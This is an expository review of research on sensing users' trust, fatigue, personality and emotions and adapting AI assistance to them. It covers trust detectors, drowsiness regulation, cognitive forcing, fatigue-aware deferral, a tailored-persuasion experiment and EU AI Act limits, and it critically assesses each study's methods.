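Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, tried to detect trust in real time from bodily signals. They recruited 48 adults and analysed data from 45. Participants imagined driving a car with a sensor that reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report they pressed "trust" or "distrust", and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right in one block of trials and right only half the time in another.

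An EEG headset recorded participants' brain activity. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and is a sign of arousal. The researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces and calculated 149 features for each. They kept 11 features from the EEG and one from skin conductance. A separate model for each participant then classified each piece as "trust" or "distrust".

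On average, the models were right on 71% of the pieces, though accuracy for individuals ranged from 55% to nearly 100%. Choosing different features for each person raised the average to 79%. The 79% is probably too high, because the researchers chose each person's features using the same data they tested the models on.

The labels depended on which block the data came from, not on the participants' own trust. Data from the reliable block counted as "trust" because people in an online version of the task had generally trusted the sensor in such blocks. But the faulty block was also more frustrating, since participants could only guess and were wrong about half the time, so the models may have detected uncertainty or annoyance rather than trust. Akash and colleagues themselves link some of the chosen EEG features to mental workload, anxiety and the complexity of a problem.

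Anything else that changed between the blocks, such as boredom or a loosening electrode, could also have helped the models. Giving some participants the faulty block first does not solve this problem, because each model learned from only one person.

The researchers tested the 12 features on 12 people whose data they had not used to choose the features, and accuracy averaged 73%. However, they trained a new model for each person on that person's own labelled data. The study therefore suggests that the same features are useful for different people, but a new user would first have to complete a training session. Neighbouring pieces of each recording also overlapped by half a second, and the researchers divided the pieces at random between training and testing, so the same moments could appear in both.

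Participants were pressing "trust" or "distrust" throughout, so a computer could also have estimated their trust from their recent choices, without any electrodes.

### Testing trust detectors on new people

In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each read 12 answers to health questions and rate how much they trusted each one, while instruments recorded their eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. The researchers trained each model on all but one participant, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for every participant.

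Using eye movements alone, the best model distinguished high from low trust 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding bodily signals did not improve this result, but it raised the variance explained in exact trust ratings from 25% to 35%.

The 73% was the highest of 20 results from different models and sets of features, and the lowest was 51%. Choosing the best result after testing tends to exaggerate how well that model would do in another test. The eye-tracking data also covered the part of the screen where participants entered their ratings, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have, and people with less trust looked around that area more.

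These eye movements are associated with trust but do not measure it directly. Sun and colleagues describe them as indicators of attention and mental load. Someone may study an answer closely because they doubt it, or because they find it useful. The bodily signals were even harder to interpret because none correlated significantly with trust. Participants' skin was warmer when a label attributed the text to AI. The paper interprets this as a sign of more stress in one passage and less stress in another.

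*PPTP* (2025) reports 81% accuracy in detecting people's trust in a robot from muscle, skin and heart signals and from how well the shared task was going, but it has a similar problem. The researchers varied trust by changing the task's difficulty. Trust and mental workload were both lowest when the task was easy and highest when it was hard, so the signals may have reflected effort rather than trust. To separate trust from workload, an experimenter would have to vary them independently, by keeping some people busy with a reliable robot and giving others plenty of time with a faulty one.

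Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, used people's choices as labels instead of their self-reported trust. Sixty participants used an app for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and chose between following an AI recommendation and a human one. A model predicted their choice with 83% accuracy from their facial expressions and skin conductance three to six seconds before the decision.

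That figure comes from a test of 12 decisions, of which the model got 10 right. Eight of the 12 were in favour of the AI, so always guessing "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. A model with a long-run accuracy of 67% would still get at least 10 right in about 18% of such tests. The researchers' chosen model for faces alone also got 10 right, so adding skin conductance did not improve accuracy. The labels record only what people chose, so the model predicts whether someone will rely on the AI but not their reason.

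### Response times, checking and switching

A computer needs no extra sensors to record much of what users do. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that skin conductance often reflects stress or arousal, and suggests that robots could also monitor whether people double-check their work. *Adjust for Trust* starts from the hypothesis that people who report more trust after one decision are more likely to switch to the AI's answer the next time they disagree with it. If so, frequent switching would be a sign of trust, and briefly asking people how much they trust the AI would help predict switching.

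The same behaviour can have several causes. A user may double-check an answer because she distrusts the system, because her employer requires it, or because she is tired and doubts herself. Response times are also hard to interpret. Tiredness slowed the students in the Berlin experiment, but the naval operators worked faster after a night awake, so a detector that treated slow work as a sign of fatigue would have missed the operators' fatigue.

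Measuring switching rates also takes a lot of data. In ten disagreements, someone who switches half the time on average has a 17% chance of switching three times or fewer and a 17% chance of switching seven times or more. If a user disagrees with the system on one case in five, ten disagreements take about 50 cases to collect, and the user's state may have changed by then. Few studies track reliance over time, as Raees and Papangelis point out, so it is unclear how quickly a real change would show up.

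Questionnaires are the most direct way to find out how someone feels, and a single question about sleepiness takes seconds to answer. However, frequent questions interrupt work, and employees may not want to tell their employer that they are exhausted. People need to answer questionnaires about lasting traits only once, but the results are poor predictors of how they act or, as Chung and Yang found with a decision tree, of how their trust will change.

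### Drowsiness warnings in cars

Fatigue detection is most widespread in vehicles. According to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report by the British transport research company TRL, the first system in a production car was Volvo's Driver Alert, which used a forward-facing camera to monitor changes in lane position. Many later systems analyse steering, often together with journey length and the time of day.

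EU law requires drowsiness warnings in cars, buses, vans and lorries that can travel faster than 70 km/h. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*, which has applied since 6 July 2022, sets out how they must work. The system must analyse the driving for signs of drowsiness, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, or wandering within the lane. In normal operation it must work without biometric information, including facial recognition. Drivers can switch off the warnings, but they come back on the next time the vehicle is started.

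These systems detect wandering within the lane, which often accompanies fatigue, but a driver who is reading a text message may also wander.

The label is the driver's own rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). The system must give a warning by level 8, when the driver is already making some effort to stay awake. The manufacturer must validate the system with at least ten drivers, who rate their sleepiness about every five minutes.

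A system can pass if it detects, on average, more than 40% of drowsy episodes, or 35% in tests on an open road. The Commission says it chose a "realistic and attainable" level because the technology was still relatively immature.

The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but its acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms, so a system that sounded constantly would meet them. UNECE's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026), a proposal to the UN's economic commission for Europe, would create a UN regulation based on the EU one.

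### Why accuracy drops for new people

Research papers often report much higher accuracy than the EU requires, but many of them test their models on people who were also in the training data. For example, a video might show Omar tired and Ruth alert. If a developer trains a model on half of each person's frames and tests it on the other half, the model can score 100% by recognising Omar's face, but it won't be able to tell whether anyone else is tired.

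Zhou, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection*, measured this effect on two sets of EEG recordings from driving simulators:

| Label taken as the truth | Accuracy with the same people in training and test | Accuracy for new people |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed for more than half of a four-second period | 97% | 85% |
| Slow reactions when the car drifted | 97% | 79% |

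Errors were about six times as common for new people. Even the lower figures may be optimistic for everyday driving, because the researchers discarded, as is usual, cases from the second set of recordings with reactions that were neither clearly fast nor clearly slow, and a real driver is often somewhere in between.

The two labels also describe different things, eyelid closure and slow reactions. Closing the eyes changes a person's EEG even when they are wide awake, and slow reactions can come from daydreaming as well as fatigue. A model could therefore predict either label well without measuring fatigue itself.

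Cameras have the same difficulty. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, note that many published accuracies above 90% come from tests in which the same drivers may appear in both the training and test data. When they tested models based on eye closure on drivers the models had never seen, accuracy was modest and differed from driver to driver. Their almost 66,000 images showed only four people, which is a small sample for learning how drivers differ.

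### Personality and emotion in text

Few people wear sensors while using a chatbot, so their messages are a more widely available source of evidence about their personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people held 20 short conversations with a language model and then completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. A second model estimated each person's traits from the conversations. The correlations between its estimates and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Because the sample was small, the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

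The researchers wrote the opening questions to bring out personality, for example by asking how someone had handled a recent mistake. People reveal less about themselves when they ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found much weaker results with 518 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. In its main comparison of three language models, the highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores for any of the five traits was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. One model gave nearly the same scores each time it was run, which shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. But the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which may have lowered the correlations. Newer models may also do better than those tested, which included GPT-4.1 Mini.

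Other work is also divided. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reported favourable results and recommended wider use of language models in psychological assessment. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) found no combination of model and instructions that gave consistently reliable yes-or-no judgements of personality.

Even a fairly good estimate of personality would do little to predict whether someone will accept a recommendation. Suppose a model's estimate of a trait has a correlation of 0.4 with the person's questionnaire score, and the score has a correlation of 0.1 with reliance. If the estimate is related to reliance only through the trait, its correlation with reliance is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so it explains less than 0.2% of the variance in reliance. A chatbot would predict acceptance better by recording whether the user followed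 its last few suggestions.

Emotions change faster than personality and might be more useful to detect. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions that each of their own posts expressed. Language models then tried to identify the emotions in the same posts. Averaged across the emotions, the models found 50% of those the writers had marked, and 38% of the emotions the models named were ones the writers had marked. Human readers found fewer of the marked emotions, and even readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found 29%.

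The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may read posts better, but people leave some feelings out of what they write. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that people reported during customer-service chats with those that outside readers saw in their messages. Agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and readers sometimes judged a message neutral when its writer had reported annoyance.

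A chatbot that looked for signs of fatigue would face the same problem. A tired user might write shorter messages with more typing errors, but so might someone in a hurry or using a phone.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector has none of these faults, and correctly identifies 80% of fatigued users and 80% of rested ones. How many of the people it flags are really fatigued depends on how common fatigue is. These are the figures for 1,000 users:

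| | 10% are fatigued | 30% are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigued users flagged | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
| Rested users flagged | 180 of 900 | 140 of 700 |
| All users flagged | 260 | 380 |
| Share of flagged users who are fatigued | 31% | 63% |

If 10% of users are fatigued and a detector classifies 80% of both fatigued and rested users correctly, more than two-thirds of its alarms are false, because the rested users it wrongly flags outnumber all the fatigued users. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector, since a program that labelled everyone "rested" would classify 90% of users correctly without detecting any fatigue.

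To make at least half the alarms correct without missing more fatigued users, the detector would have to correctly classify about 91% of rested users instead of 80%. Waiting for a second alarm could also help. If the errors on two readings were independent, 64 fatigued and 36 rested users would be flagged twice, so 64% of the double alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a user whose eyelids naturally droop may trigger a false alarm from a camera-based detector every time.

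The time of day can help too. If 10% of doctors are fatigued at noon and 30% at four in the morning, a detector reading that indicates fatigue is much more likely to be correct at night. How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does next, since an unnecessary suggestion to take a break does less harm than locking a doctor out of her work.

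## Adapting recommendations to the person

Suppose a camera gives a 70% chance that Priya, the doctor who reads X-rays, is tired. An adaptive system could use this estimate to change how it helps her, in several ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether advice appears | The system hides its recommendation when it is probably wrong |
| When it appears | Priya records her own answer first |
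| What comes with it | More evidence, a warning or a forced wait |
| How the system words it | A warmer or more businesslike tone |
| Who decides | The AI or a colleague takes the case |

A mistaken estimate matters more for some of these changes than for others. If Priya is actually rested, recording her answer first takes her a few seconds, but taking the case away from her may lead to a worse decision.

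### The control loop and its goal

An adaptive system repeatedly estimates the person's state, chooses a form of help, and uses the person's response to update the estimate. A thermostat works similarly, but it can measure the temperature directly. An X-ray system can record at once whether Priya accepted its advice, but a test that shows whether she was right may come weeks later.

Aiming for acceptance can favour the worse design. Suppose Priya reads 100 X-rays, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80. With a bare recommendation, she accepts 78 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. When the system also shows its evidence, she accepts 76 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Acceptance falls from 94 to 82, but her correct decisions rise from 82 to 90. The loop should optimise for correct decisions, with some allowance for time and for how serious each kind of error is,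 and use acceptance only as a clue to the person's state.

### Warning people when a system becomes unreliable

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an online experiment in which participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photo themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a storm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator showed the inspection's reliability throughout.

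The system counted a choice as over-trust if the person used the automatic inspection when a manual one would have been more accurate. It gave a warning if this happened at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. Different groups received different warnings:

| Warning | Manual checks, good weather | Manual checks, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
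| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people hardly changed their behaviour, even though they could see and hear the storm and the indicator showed that reliability had dropped. The written warning had the largest effect, perhaps because it mentioned the choice they had just made.

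The groups' differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are about what the extra checking should produce. Manual inspections during the storm were right about 86% of the time, so checking 63% of the sites manually should give 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73% correct results, and checking 22% should give 58%. On a separate measure of distinguishing roads with potholes from roads without them, the group with the written warning did significantly better than the group with no warning.

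However, 78 of the 194 participants steered off course and did not finish, leaving groups of 18 to 29 people. Okamura and Yamada also controlled the weather, so their system always had the right information about when manual inspection was better. A hospital would have to estimate both the AI's accuracy and Priya's. No group saw the written warning at other times, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its timing from that of its wording.

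The method works without detecting why someone relies on a failing system, which is a practical advantage. The same warning could help someone who trusts machines too much or someone who is too tired to check.

### Choosing how much evidence to show

A warning to be careful gives people nothing new to check. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) instead varied how much evidence came with a robot's advice. Participants searched simulated buildings, half of which contained gunmen, and chose light or heavy armour before entering each one. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, or 23 if there were gunmen inside, because the participant then had to recover from an injury. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. The robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70% of the time.

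Following this robot was often a mistake. When it recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, against 7 in heavy armour. Light armour saves time only if the chance of gunmen is below 20%. Participants with no other information should therefore have worn heavy armour every time, and a system that persuaded them to accept more advice would have slowed them down.

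The robot had three levels of transparency. At the low level, it gave only its report and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected, and the high level added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could judge for themselves.

Akash and colleagues assumed that a person's trust is either high or low at any moment, and likewise their workload. The system can't observe either one, so it estimates trust from whether the person follows the advice and workload from how long they take to respond. The researchers calculated the necessary probabilities from 196 people who had used the three displays. At the start, the chance of high trust was 87.1%. People with high trust rejected 2.13% of recommendations, and people with low trust rejected 99.7%. If someone rejects the first recommendation, the chance that their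 trust is high becomes:

(0.871 × 0.0213) / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) = 0.13

One rejection therefore lowers the trust estimate from 87% to 13%. In this model, "high trust" mostly means that the person followed the latest recommendation. The workload estimate has a similar weakness, because someone who takes longer may simply be studying the images.

The system then chose the display with the best expected result, balancing good decisions against fast responses. When the two goals had equal weight, it never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to read. When good decisions had 91% or 95% of the weight, it showed the images mainly to people who seemed very trusting, since these people were the most likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

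In tests with another 197 people, always showing the images led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between always using low transparency and always using high transparency, on both decisions and speed. Designers could use them to choose a compromise, but switching between displays at random would probably also give intermediate results. The researchers did not test random switching, so their results don't show that estimating trust and workload helped.

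### Making people think first

Extra evidence helps only if people use it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to make people think about a decision before they can accept the AI's advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with advice that appeared immediately. Its 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or make their own decision first. The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the results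 combine them:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI gave wrong advice for a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have raised people's trust threshold in the acceptance formula, so that they rejected more advice, both right and wrong.

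Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This rough estimate suggests that an adaptive system should add friction where its own advice is least reliable, as well as when the user seems careless.

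The experiment also compared people high and low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and *To Trust or to Think* concludes that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. But the two reductions differ by only 7 points, which could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, both groups also got much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The clearest advantage for people high in need for cognition was in getting the whole answer right, including the replacement.

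People high in need for cognition also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, participants as a whole did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A system that adapted to satisfaction ratings would therefore tend to remove the designs that helped people catch errors.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. Raees and Papangelis list it among the more promising ways to improve reliance on AI, but *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The 373 participants were judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

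The type of prompt may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a writing experiment in which prompts about the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance without increasing mental load. Participants found "what if" prompts more helpful for giving feedback to the AI, but those prompts reduced overreliance less consistently. The paper suggests giving more structured prompts to people who seldom revise their first judgement and lighter ones to people who already reflect a lot.

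### Choosing the kind of help for each person

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that takes need for cognition into account. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each decision, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

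The researchers first gave 142 people help chosen largely at random. They then sorted the decisions into 64 situations according to the person's need for cognition, the topic, whether the AI was right, and two measures of the person's knowledge. To maximise accuracy, the system used whichever kind of help had led to the most right answers in each situation. Each of the 256 combinations of situation and help had only about 13 decisions on average, from a total of 3,408.

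In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this adaptive help led to more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the first, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

Most of this improvement came from hiding the AI's advice when it was wrong. The researchers gave the system this information in advance, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Because there were only two options, a system with this information could have shown the right answer every time. A real system would have to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

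Personality had little to do with the improvement. The best choices of help for accuracy were similar for people high and low in need for cognition, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.10). But when the AI was wrong, the button was sometimes as good as no help for people low in need for cognition, because they seldom pressed it. In the first set of data, they pressed it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

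Buçinca and colleagues also tried to choose the help that would teach people the most, and this time the best choices depended on need for cognition. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from this help than from help chosen for accuracy, but in the larger second experiment they did not. Neither experiment gave people help designed for the other personality group, so the results can't show that matching help to personality made a difference.

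A system could let people choose the kind of help they get instead of estimating what suits them. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people put together investment portfolios with two AI assistants. One recommended investments, while the other asked people to write down their reasoning and then commented on it. The second led to slightly better results and fitted people's own thinking better, but the first took less effort and gave them more new ideas. Preferences were evenly split and seemed to depend on personality, expertise and how people usually make decisions. The study is too small to establish which traits matter, and the findings on cognitive forcing suggest that people might not choose the assistant that helps them most.

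### Pairing human and AI personalities

An AI system can also adapt its manner to the user without changing its advice. The largest experiment on this idea is *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, in which 1,258 people worked with AI partners to make advertisements for a real think tank. The researchers varied the AI's Big Five traits by instructing it to be, for example, more or less agreeable.

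The teams produced 7,266 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated. The researchers also ran advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly 5 million times. Extraverted people paired with a conscientious AI produced the lowest-quality advertisements. The next worst pairings were conscientious people with an agreeable AI, and neurotic people with a conscientious AI.

These results concern the quality of joint work, not whether people accepted the AI's recommendations or accepted the right ones. Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 pairings, so one or two could look unusually bad by chance. Before choosing an AI's personality for each user, a designer would want to see the same pairings do badly on a different task too.

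In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards in which a voice assistant gave an older man messages that ranged in urgency from reminders to emergency alerts. Each participant saw an assistant that was high or low in either agreeableness or extraversion. The assistant explained each message by referring either to earlier conversations or to live information from home sensors.

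Participants rated the assistant, Robin, higher when it was more agreeable, whichever information it used. Sensor information improved their ratings more when Robin was less extraverted, and they especially valued it in emergencies. This is a reason to adapt explanations to the situation, but the study did not test whether different people need different assistants. Participants rated messages addressed to someone else, so their answers don't show whether they would have checked the stove themselves if Robin had told them to.

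Mathur and colleagues describe earlier research in which extraverted users preferred extraverted voice assistants, but introverted users had no preference for introverted ones. An assistant that copied its user's personality would therefore not suit everyone, even if the only aim were for users to like it.

### When to hand over the decision

The most drastic change is to let the AI make the decision when the person seems too tired. Leila, another doctor, is right 85% of the time when rested and 70% when tired, and her AI system is right 80% of the time. If t is the chance that she is tired, her expected accuracy is (85 − 15t)%. The AI does better only if this is below 80%, so t must be more than one third.

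This is a demanding test for the fatigue detector described earlier, which correctly classifies 80% of both tired and rested people. If doctors like Leila make 1,000 decisions in all, and the AI takes over whenever the detector flags someone, the results depend on how common fatigue is:

| | 10% of decisions made while tired | 30% of decisions made while tired |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged decisions | 260 | 380 |
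| Share of flagged decisions made while tired | 31% | 63% |
| Doctors' accuracy on flagged decisions | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| AI's accuracy on flagged decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if doctors make all of them | 835 | 805 |
| Correct decisions if the AI takes flagged ones | 834 | 822 |

Acting on a fatigue detector's flags gains nothing when fatigue is rare, because most of the flagged doctors are rested and still do slightly better than the AI on average. When fatigue is more common, acting on the same detector's flags leads to 17 more correct decisions in every 1,000.

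Leila's fatigue affects whether she or the AI should decide only when the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 85%. Below 70%, she should decide herself even when tired. Above 85%, the AI would be more accurate than she is even when she is rested, so on accuracy alone there would be no reason to detect fatigue. As AI systems improve, they may become more accurate than a rested person in more decisions.

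However, the calculation treats all cases alike. Leila might be better than the AI at spotting rare fractures even at the end of a night shift, while the AI might be better at routine ones throughout the day. She and the AI might also do better together than either alone. A more useful system would account for the case as well as the doctor.

### Fatigue-aware learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, a program learns which cases an AI should decide and which it should pass to a person. Earlier methods assume that the person's accuracy stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that accounts for fatigue by estimating it from the number of cases the person has already handled.

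FALCON's simulated people first warm up and then tire. If n is the number of cases handled so far, accuracy during the warm-up is:

s + (a − s)(n/h)²

Here s is the starting accuracy, a is the peak, and h is the number of cases needed to reach it. After that, accuracy declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum, b:

b + (a − b) / (1 + exp(k(n − m)))

The decline is halfway complete after m cases, and k sets how steep it is. In a session of 200 cases, with one of the paper's sets of values, a person's accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, and is still 98% after 50. It then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

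FALCON uses the image and the count to assign each case to the person or the AI. Each case assigned to the person adds one to the count, and as the count rises, the person's decisions eventually become less accurate. This is a reason to save the person for cases where the AI is likely to fail.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, receiving a reward for every correct decision, whether the person or the AI makes it. It also receives a penalty, which grows whenever the person's share of the work moves outside a set range. To have the AI decide about 40% of cases, for example, the researchers set a range of 55% to 65% for the person. The simulated people tire at different rates, so that FALCON can work with someone new without first measuring how they tire.

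Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday objects, emotional photographs, colon tissue and mouse bone. They averaged accuracy over every division of the work, from the person deciding everything to the AI deciding everything. FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. On the everyday objects, they also tested three patterns of fatigue without training FALCON specifically for them:

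| Simulated fatigue | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Normal | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Rapid | 71.7% | 67.5% |

No tired people took part in any of these tests. The simulated people followed the same kind of fatigue curve in training and testing, so the results show that FALCON works if fatigue follows that curve. In one test, the researchers applied a curve from an older study of radiologists reading mammograms to simulated decisions about colon tissue. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The paper calls this test a real-world human study in one heading, although the paper later states that the evaluation used simulated performance.

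Real people may tire quite differently from the simulated ones. The naval operators who searched sonar scans after a night awake found about as many targets as before, and the students supervising drones recovered some of their accuracy when they could see the end was near. In the simulation, people do not recover until the next session, every case is equally tiring, and a person at a given level of fatigue is as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one.

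Counting cases requires no cameras or electrodes, but it leaves out sleep and time of day. If Leila starts her shift after a night awake, FALCON would treat her as rested because her count is zero.

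## Legal and ethical limits on using a person's state

An estimate of when someone is likely to accept advice can help to protect that person or to exploit them. A hospital that estimates that Leila is tired can ask a colleague to check the X-rays she has read, while an online shop can use a similar estimate to offer a customer an expensive extended warranty when they are tired.

Exploitation can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose customers accept a warranty 4% of the time by day and 7% of the time late at night, but half of the night buyers cancel within a month, compared with a tenth of the day buyers. A program rewarded for sales will learn to make the offer at night, while one rewarded for warranties that customers keep will slightly favour the day, when 3.6% of offers lead to a kept warranty, compared with 3.5% at night.

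### An experiment on tailored persuasion

One worry is that chatbots are more persuasive when they know more about their users. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

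They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone and did not tell people how to decide. For about half the participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For about half, it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. These two features were combined to make four versions of the assistant. Afterwards, participants decided again:

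| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both left it about as persuasive. Which version people used made no detectable difference to their decisions. Across all versions, 57% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, compared with 9.5% of those who had rejected it.

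Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring may have signalled an attempt to persuade, or seemed out of place in a neutral tone. It also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. The assistant announced that it was using the person's background, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that tailors its answers secretly. The experiment also did not test tailoring to a passing state, such as choosing a moment when someone is tired.

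The 57% overstates the assistant's influence if some people would have changed their minds anyway. Every participant talked to an assistant that disagreed with the experts, so there was no comparison group. The experts also had no chance to reply to the assistant. Because the scenario had no correct answer, the experiment cannot show whether people made worse decisions.

The findings on personality are another reason not to treat trust as a guide to reliance. More agreeable people trusted the assistant more but were less likely to reject the budget after talking to it (β = −0.14). If trust stayed the same, a one-point increase on the five-point agreeableness scale would lower a 57% chance of rejecting the budget to about 50%. Including the effect of the extra trust would weaken β to about −0.10.

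Yazan and colleagues think agreeable people held on to the experts' opinion. Agreeing with one adviser here meant disagreeing with another, so agreeableness might have the opposite effect when the AI is the only adviser. The result could also be chance, since testing five unrelated traits would produce at least one significant link about 23% of the time. Conscientious people also trusted the assistant more, but were no more or less likely to follow it. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's honesty and impartiality less but relied on it more (β = 0.18).

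If a chatbot without personalisation can change this many decisions, rules against personalisation would leave much of the risk in place. Yazan and colleagues recommend that safety audits include assistants that don't personalise, and measure what people decide as well as what they think.

### Emotions at work and in education

The EU's AI Act restricts several ways of using a person's state. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission explains its interpretation of this ban in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

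Fatigue falls outside the ban. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, classes pain and fatigue as physical states and gives the example of detecting tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, which here includes faces, voices, heartbeats, brain activity and typing rhythm. These distinctions lead to different results for systems that look quite similar:

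| System | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A camera estimates whether a driver is tired | Allowed, because fatigue is not an emotion |
| A call centre infers its employees' anger from their voices | Banned |
| A call centre infers its customers' anger from their voices | Allowed, because the ban protects staff and students |
| An employer's software infers mood from the words in a message | Allowed, because the words are not biometric data |
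| An employer's software infers mood from typing rhythm | Banned |

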